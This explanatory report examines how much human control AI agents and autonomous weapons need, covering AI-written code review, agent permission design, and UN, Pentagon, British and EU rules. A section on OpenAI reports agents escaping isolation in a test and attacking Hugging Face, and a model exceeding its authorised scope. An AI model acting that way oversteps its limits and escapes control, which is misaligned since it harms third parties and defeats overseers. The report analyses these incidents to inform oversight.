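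Developers started using AI in different months. The researchers compared the change in each person's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that raised everyone's output in a particular month. It doesn't fully remove the effect of developers choosing when to start and how heavily to use AI.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute a smaller increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level, and some other methods gave lower estimates. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so splitting work into smaller pieces can't alone explain the increase.

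| | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. By these figures, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after.

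So far this doesn't seem to have caused obvious faults at the company. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of the total. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other code. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. These figures are some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden problems like these. Other firms may also gain less, because this company had generous budgets and many new projects, where the gain was much larger than in old code.

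The wider evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations and finds that human review generally falls as signs of AI automation increase. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the data by contributor removes this gap. Among "fleet operators", a label that suggests people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% before agents came into use.

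Findings on speed also differ. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, perhaps because agents got narrower tasks. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. The second comparison is fairer and suggests that AI-written code isn't easier to review.

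A team with too many changes to review carefully can prevent more harm by focusing on the riskiest ones. As an invented example, suppose a team receives 200 changes a week and has time to review either all of them hurriedly or half of them carefully. A hurried review prevents 30% of the potential harm from a change, and a careful one prevents 70%. Reviewing everything hurriedly therefore prevents 30% of the total harm, while carefully reviewing a random half prevents 35%. If the team can identify the half that contains 90% of the potential harm, carefully reviewing that half prevents 63%. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, instead of letting that depend on the backlog.

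### The Pentagon's rule for critical software

The US military has adopted a rule that bases the level of review for AI-generated code on the consequences of an error. Under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Other AI-generated code goes through the same types of review and security testing as code that people write. This includes AI-generated automated tests, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Reviewing these tests is sensible because an agent that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake in both the code and its test.

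The Department of War also requires protection "consistent with system criticality" for software that performs critical functions, and wants that protection automated as far as possible. Its instruction does not cover research and prototypes until they go into use, presumably because a fault in a prototype does less harm.

This seems a better use of reviewers' time than giving every change the same attention. But someone has to decide which functions are critical, and a change elsewhere can affect them. For example, a targeting program might use a harmless-looking routine that converts feet to metres. A reviewer might also satisfy such a rule on paper by clicking "approve" without comment, as happened with half of the pull requests in the study by He and colleagues.

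Under the instruction, developers remain "fully accountable" for AI-generated code, which is fair if they have the time and skill to check it. But it also tells the department to remove friction and deliver software faster, so commanders could easily end up with more code than their developers can check, and the developers would be blamed for it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had to tighten its controls after AI agents escaped its control. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, where that work didn't meet stricter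 controls. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking capabilities.

After further incidents that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and more of its work with agents. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

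These decisions follow fairly directly from the five factors. The incidents showed that the systems warranted less trust and that they could harm other companies. OpenAI couldn't yet exercise the control it thought necessary, so it left some systems off and narrowed access to others. It lost time and money through the delay, but waiting wasn't dangerous, as it would be with an incoming missile.

The condition for resuming is weaker, because OpenAI itself decides when it is confident. A condition that outsiders could check might require a set number of test runs in which no agent exceeds its limits. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean runs would support the claim that agents exceed their limits in fewer than one in a thousand runs, at least under test conditions.

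### One agent, three tasks

The earlier formula for the value of a human check can be used to set the level of control for each of an agent's tasks. Suppose a shop uses one agent to rename files in a spare copy of a folder, change records in its live customer database and pay suppliers. All the numbers here are invented. The agent is wrong 1% of the time in each task. A careful reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes and never blocks a correct action. The review costs £1 for the files, £10 for the database and £3 for a payment. Doing nothing is worth zero.

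| Action | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Value unchecked | Value with careful review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename files in a copy | £2 | £2 | £1.96 | £0.97 |
| Change the live database, no backup | £50 | £20,000 | −£150.50 | −£20.50 |
| Change it with a backup, every mistake noticed in time | £50 | £500 | £44.50 | £38.00 |
| Change it with a backup, one mistake in ten noticed too late | £50 | £2,450 on average | £25.00 | £32.15 |
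| Pay a supplier £1,000 | £10 | £1,000 | −£0.10 | £3.90 |
| Pay a supplier £50 at most | £10 | £50 | £9.40 | £6.75 |

The agent should rename the files without asking. If it gets them wrong, someone deletes the copy and starts again, so even a perfect check would save only two pence per action. Similarly, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the agent can edit files inside the project without a check because developers can review those edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.

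Without a backup, the agent shouldn't touch the live database. Careful review reduces the expected loss but doesn't remove it. If a reviewer caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as the paid testers did, the shop would be about £123 worse off per change, even if the review were free. A tested backup helps far more than a reviewer here because it reduces the worst likely harm from £20,000 to £500, the cost of restoring the records and sorting out the orders placed since the backup.

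But a backup helps only if someone notices the mistake while a good copy still exists. If the shop discovers one mistake in ten only after overwriting its old backups, the average harm rises to £2,450 and careful review becomes worthwhile again. The shop could instead keep backups for longer, or run each change on a copy of the database first and compare the results. None of this would help if the agent published customers' addresses, because restoring the records wouldn't make the addresses private again.

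Before a shop's AI agent makes a £1,000 payment, a person should approve it, because the shop may not get the money back. If each payment is limited to £50 and there is also a daily limit, checking each one is a waste of time. The shop could also hold larger payments until the evening and approve them together, so that the agent could keep working all day and the reviewer could notice if an invoice appeared twice.

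These answers may change with how much risk the owner will accept. An owner whose business couldn't survive the loss of its customer records might insist on both a backup and a review, even where letting the agent act alone would be better on average.

The table also assumes that the agent can do only the task in its row. If the agent renaming files also has the password to the live database, a misunderstanding could turn the safest task into the most dangerous one. The level of human control should then depend on the most harm the agent could do with its access. Isolation keeps the password away from the agent, but Anthropic notes that people have to configure each new capability, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The incidents at OpenAI also show that isolation can fail, so an organisation needs to test it as carefully as it tests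 the agent.

### How much freedom to give an agent

More autonomy is easiest to justify where people can test the result and undo it, as they often can with code. An agent that runs overnight can have work ready for review by morning, whereas one that asks permission after ten minutes may wait until morning for an answer. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to intervene when it matters. Its later experiment supports the claim about approval, which caught few dangerous commands. The claim about intervention needs more evidence, because a person can't intervene effectively without noticing the problem, and an agent may delete something in less time than it takes to read the command.

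Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when people use them more freely. But it accepts that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than running a test on code, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

According to Anthropic's summary, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. There is good reason to expect this, since each permission that people give up removes a chance to stop a mistake, and each new tool adds to what a mistake can damage. People rarely caught the dangerous command, so that chance was often worth little. This is an argument against requiring approval for every action, but it doesn't show that an agent would be safe with no limits, no automated check and nobody able to stop it.

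The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Anthropic's auto mode still blocks some actions and returns control to the user after repeated blocks, so it doesn't give the agent full autonomy. The disagreement matters more for an agent that can get its own accounts and money, or change the limits on its access. If the agent could switch off backups and spending caps, they would no longer contain the harm. By contrast, a developer who leaves an agent running unsupervised all night in an isolated copy, with no passwords and no way to pay for anything, can delete all its work the next morning.

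## Written rules on human control of weapons and high-risk AI

Armies have to follow government rules, and so do companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as policing or hiring. Four sets of rules deal directly with how much human control a system needs: a text that governments agreed at the UN in September 2026, a Pentagon directive, British defence policy and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Each makes the answer depend on context, as Boardman and Butcher did. Some specify more fully than others which parts of the context matter, but none gives a method for weighing them.

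### The question the UN chair asked

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In 2023 its members told a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) to agree on elements of a new instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

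British delegates distinguished judgement from control. Judgement means deciding where, when and how to use a weapon, and assessing the legal risks. Control is the means of intervening and of limiting the weapon's effects. For example, a commander who sends an armed drone into a valley for an hour exercises judgement in choosing the place and time, and control through whatever mechanism makes the drone leave when the hour ends.

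In May 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked which contextual factors should decide the amount and timing of this control. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) summarises the replies. Ireland, which gave the fullest reply, listed the place (the open sea may need less direct control than a city), the difficulty of telling the target from civilians or wounded soldiers, and the system's abilities, predictability and reliability. France added the system's transparency, the way it learns, and the chance that targets or surroundings change during a mission. The Interagency Institute, an observer, warned that human control is meaningful only while operations stay slow enough for people to think.

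These replies cover trust and consequence fairly well. But in Varella's summary nobody proposed an acceptable level of risk, or said how much military benefit would justify less control. Nor did anyone explain what to do when the factors conflict, for example when a very reliable weapon is meant for use in a crowded city.

Human Rights Watch thought the question was backwards, because the level of control people have over a weapon should determine where they may use it. This is a useful correction, since an army that starts from the place may convince itself that little control is enough there, and then take the same weapon somewhere else. If it starts from the control its operators can actually exercise, it has to rule out the places where that isn't enough.

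The chair had also asked whether control must be direct. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said it need not always be direct, and Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. Russia accepted limits on the type of target, duration, area and scale as forms of control, provided each state could choose its own methods. The Red Cross wanted people to keep control of a weapon's effects, which doesn't require steering the weapon constantly. Human Rights Watch replied that a kill switch is of little use if the operator has no time to use it, and that preset limits become less meaningful as time passes.

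The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the term itself. American delegates argued that the law of war contains no such requirement and that governments already interpret the term differently. They preferred a detailed list of existing duties and measures for meeting them. Britain and Australia agreed that human control isn't a separate legal requirement, but they supported the term because people must have control in order to obey the law.

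### The wording of September 2026

According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States rejected the phrase "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The two phrases mean very different things, because good faith describes the commander's state of mind, and a commander can act in good faith with a weapon that nobody can stop.

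A draft report circulated in July still required human judgement and control, with four measures for achieving it. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to keep these measures. The draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for tests in realistic and varied conditions.

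The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair calls the requirement "control and human judgment". Türkiye used the same words just before the adoption. In this new word order, "human" describes only the judgment, so the phrase no longer clearly requires control by a person, a requirement the United States had opposed. A state could more easily claim that software that keeps a drone inside its permitted area provides all the control required, though such software can be a very good safeguard.

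Governments also disagree about what they accepted. According to a United Nations transcript from that evening, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. It also thought a weapon could act by itself within mission limits that a person had authorised. Austria said the result was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs were missing. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the adoption.

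The group did define more precisely which weapons it meant. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. In a note for the record, the chair distinguished a specific group of targets, such as one formation that the attackers have identified themselves, from a category within which the weapon selects targets. The definition would apparently cover a weapon sent to find and attack any tank, but not one sent against a particular column of tanks. This draws the line where people stop choosing the targets, which seems sensible.

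A drawback of including the word "identify" is that it narrows the definition. Austria warned in 2025 that the word would leave only one of the chair's five examples of loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) within the definition. The United States wanted the word partly to exclude old contact mines, which explode without identifying anything.

### The Review Conference in November

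The experts could only make recommendations, and the treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

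The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker decision. Governments have two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and the experts are to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

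Russia led the resistance, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Diplomats told the newspaper that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans were reluctant to accept binding rules but sought a compromise. The report also lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. But elsewhere it describes European and NATO states in general as open to a new protocol, so some of these positions may be less firm than the list suggests.

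Since any one of the 128 members can block a decision, two more years of talks may well produce little. The alternative is a treaty outside the convention, like the one that banned cluster munitions in 2008. Governments that want strict rules could write them quickly, but the states that build the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

### "Appropriate levels" in the Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon has had its own rule since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09, from 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare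 and even functions of one weapon. The service adds that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so nobody has to control it by hand.

This wording is at least as vague as the UN phrase that American delegates called too open to interpretation. The Pentagon can reasonably defend it, though, because its own officials settle what it means, while no international body could do that for a hundred governments. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must review and approve an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the military fields it. The review covers such things as testing, safeguards against failure and whether the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended.

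Some weapons are exempt from this review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised defences, such as Phalanx, that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. It doesn't extend to weapons that select people as targets. The exemption is probably the clearest case of a written rule that combines several of the five factors. Tempo has to be high, the weapon has to save people, and the choice of targets and an operator who can stop the firing have to limit the harm from a mistake.

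A weapon that meets these conditions is exempt only from the special review. It must still allow appropriate human judgment, so the exemption doesn't mean a fast attack justifies having no control. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, where a missed attack may destroy only equipment. The benefit there is much smaller, so the case for a lighter review is weaker. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, with no limit on how much weight that benefit can be given.

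The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordering yearly reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version. The update could matter a lot because the revised targeting doctrine already foresees fully autonomous systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions and warns that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

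Trump's memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also calls for contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the government relies on or prevent its use. This protects the government's control from its suppliers, but does not help an operator notice a wrong target. WTOP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US special operations, told a conference he can imagine AI deciding what to hit, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

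### Confidence and reliance in British policy

Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, according to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance. The ministry argued that requiring live supervision could be needlessly restrictive, since a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles may have to open fire before anyone could react.

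Under JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, the more people rely on a system, the more confidence they need in it. A program that sorts maintenance records can be fairly unproven if a mechanic checks its suggestions, but it needs much stronger evidence once the mechanic stops checking. The earlier formula likewise sets a much stricter standard for a machine that nobody checks.

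The British principle also covers approval that is only nominal. An officer who approves each target but sees no evidence beyond the software's output relies on the software almost completely, so his approval shouldn't lower the standard the software has to meet. But the principle works only if someone measures how much people rely on a system in practice, which can't be learned from a design document that describes a careful reviewer. The principle by itself also doesn't set how much confidence is enough.

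British statements at the UN in 2026 give no sign of a change. In September the delegation welcomed the experts' report and wanted to continue within the convention.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. It classes some civilian systems as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

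Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements overlap a great deal with Boardman and Butcher's six dimensions, though Article 14 does not explicitly require that overseers have enough time. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, but this may not help much. Years of experience only partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions, and a short warning in a training course is unlikely to do better.

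For one group of systems, the Act replaces "commensurate" with a number. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. How much the second person adds depends on the word "separately". Suppose each of them, working alone, catches 70% of false matches. If their errors are independent, 9% of the false matches get past both. If the second officer can see that the first has already agreed, and so catches only 20% of what the first one missed, 24% get through. (These numbers are invented.)

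The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so legislators can remove the check in some of the cases where an innocent person has most to lose. Skipping it could be justified in an urgent search for a kidnapped child, but it is hard to see why a second look would be disproportionate before an arrest that could wait ten minutes.

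Most of these duties haven't started yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay gives companies time to build real oversight, but it also means nobody will know for years how strictly regulators read "commensurate".

### How the rules treat the five factors

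| Factor | Replies at the UN, 2025 | Pentagon directive | British policy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed required | One observer warned about it | Lighter review for some fast defences | A reason to accept limits set in advance | Not mentioned in Article 14 |
| Trust | Reliability and predictability | Realistic testing | Confidence must match reliance | Overseers must know the system's limits |
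| Consequence | Civilians nearby, type of target | No exemption for selecting people | Part of the case-by-case assessment | Oversight must match the risks |
| Acceptable risk | No level proposed | Left to senior officials | Left to the officials responsible | Article 9: remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" |
| Operational benefit | Not offered as a reason for less control | Waiver for urgent military need | Needless restriction counts against control | Not mentioned in Article 14 |

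The rules agree most about reliability and possible harm. They leave acceptable risk for someone to decide later, and they address benefit mostly through exceptions and waivers. This may be unavoidable in a general rule, since a number of mistakes that is tolerable for a mine-clearing robot would be unacceptable for an armed drone. But a rule could still require whoever decides to write down how many mistakes they will accept. The senior reviewers at the Pentagon, for example, could record how many wrong engagements in a thousand they expect and why they accept them. Their successors could then compare the forecast with what happened.

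Exceptions can also leave the benefit unexamined, because when an official waives a review for urgent need, nobody has to show that the benefit outweighed the added risk or that a slower method would have lost that benefit. Hegseth's counter-drone memo at least makes commanders consider the risk of delay openly, though it does so one-sidedly.

### Whether some uses should be banned whatever the benefit

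The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots hold that some uses are unacceptable however great the benefit. In its working paper, the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would allow all other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The second restriction was in earlier drafts but had been removed by July 2026.

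How long a weapon's information about a target stays useful depends partly on what the target is. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries soldiers. If the bus has gone back to carrying commuters by the time the weapon finds it, the weapon may still recognise it as the same bus. A tank rarely changes its purpose like that, so old information about it stays useful for longer.

The Red Cross gives three reasons against using autonomous weapons to target people. First, the weapon would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which that wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful killing. Second, police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals could acquire them.

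All three are predictions. The second and third are strong even if the technology works well, because a weapon that recognises people very accurately would be more useful to a criminal. The first could weaken if machines became better at recognising surrender than frightened soldiers are. The UN General Assembly allows for that possibility in resolution 80/57, recognising that new technologies could in some circumstances help to protect civilians better.

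Others object on moral grounds that don't depend on error rates. The Red Cross has said that nobody should ever hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine has neither morality nor mortality and so shouldn't have power over human life. On this view, someone about to be killed is entitled to have another person, who understands what death is, make that decision. That entitlement shouldn't be weighed against faster attacks or fewer lost operators.

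One reply is that war already kills people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, but he does decide to shell that trench at that moment. Someone who releases a weapon to search a district for fighters decides much less about each death. The difference is one of degree, so it is hard to find the point at which a claim was violated.

A second reply is that the possible victims might prefer the machine. If soldiers in a village would kill twenty civilians by mistake and a machine would kill ten, most villagers would presumably choose the machine. They might choose differently if the same technology let an army attack ten times as many villages, or let a local gang hunt its rivals. The moral objection seems weakest against a machine that does spare lives in a given attack. It is stronger as a reason to require a person to make a specific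 decision about each attack. A general order to search and kill would not meet that requirement.

The Red Cross's distinction doesn't follow exactly from the moral objection either. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank usually kills its crew, and nobody considers their deaths any more than those of soldiers on foot. The Red Cross's proposal is easier to defend as a practical rule, because a tank is easier to identify than a combatant, and inspectors or courts can more easily establish whether a weapon was designed to look for people than whether its users exercised enough judgement.

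The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines is a precedent. It defines them in nearly the same words, as mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Its members agreed to give up such mines even where they were useful. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack. A ban whose text disregards benefit can still lose members when the benefit seems large enough. It may do a lot of good in the meantime, though, because it limits production and makes the weapon harder to buy.

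### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the law of war fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form. This position has some merit, because existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, excessive civilian harm and weapons that can't distinguish civilians from military targets, whether a person or a machine carries out the attack. A detailed treaty could also become outdated, or require human approval that is worthless in practice.

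Under a flexible standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a state has chosen well. The US Army's loose reading of "positive human control" for Patriot is an example. Austria warned of many national interpretations, and a flexible standard does not address this problem unless states at least publish how they apply it. Specific measures, such as the tests and limits in the experts' text, would help even if governments never agree on what the phrase about control means.

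Existing law also includes the rule of proportionality, under which an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A larger advantage can therefore justify more civilian harm, which might seem to support accepting less human control in exchange for greater benefit.

The proportionality rule doesn't imply that a larger advantage can justify less control, because it applies only to attacks on lawful targets. Nobody may aim at civilians, however great the advantage, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. An army therefore can't use proportionality to excuse a weapon that often mistakes civilians for soldiers. The advantage must also come from the attack itself, whereas operational benefit in Boardman and Butcher's sense can include lower costs or fewer staff. Finally, the rule requires someone to weigh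 the harm against the advantage, which is impossible if less control means that nobody can estimate the harm.

The duty to take precautions comes closer to a trade-off between checking and military need. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their target, and what is feasible depends partly on the military situation. A crew with five seconds left can lawfully check much less than a staff officer with a week. Faster tempo and greater military benefit therefore reduce the checking that the law requires. But attackers must also choose their weapons and methods to minimise civilian harm. A commander who picks a system too fast for anyone to supervise, when a slower one would achieve the same result, can't easily argue that there was no time to check.

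Human Rights Watch argued in the 2025 consultation that someone must judge proportionality at the time of the attack, because the situation changes quickly. Germany and France put more weight on decisions made beforehand. How much this difference matters depends mostly on how long the weapon operates. Suppose a commander has confirmed that a road is free of civilians, and each hour after that carries a 2% chance that some arrive. If the weapon operates for one hour, his judgement will probably still hold at the end. After ten hours, the chance that civilians have arrived is about 18%, and he would need to check again, or the weapon would need to pause for his approval. On the open sea, where the hourly chance might be a hundred times smaller, he could reasonably leave it running for longer.
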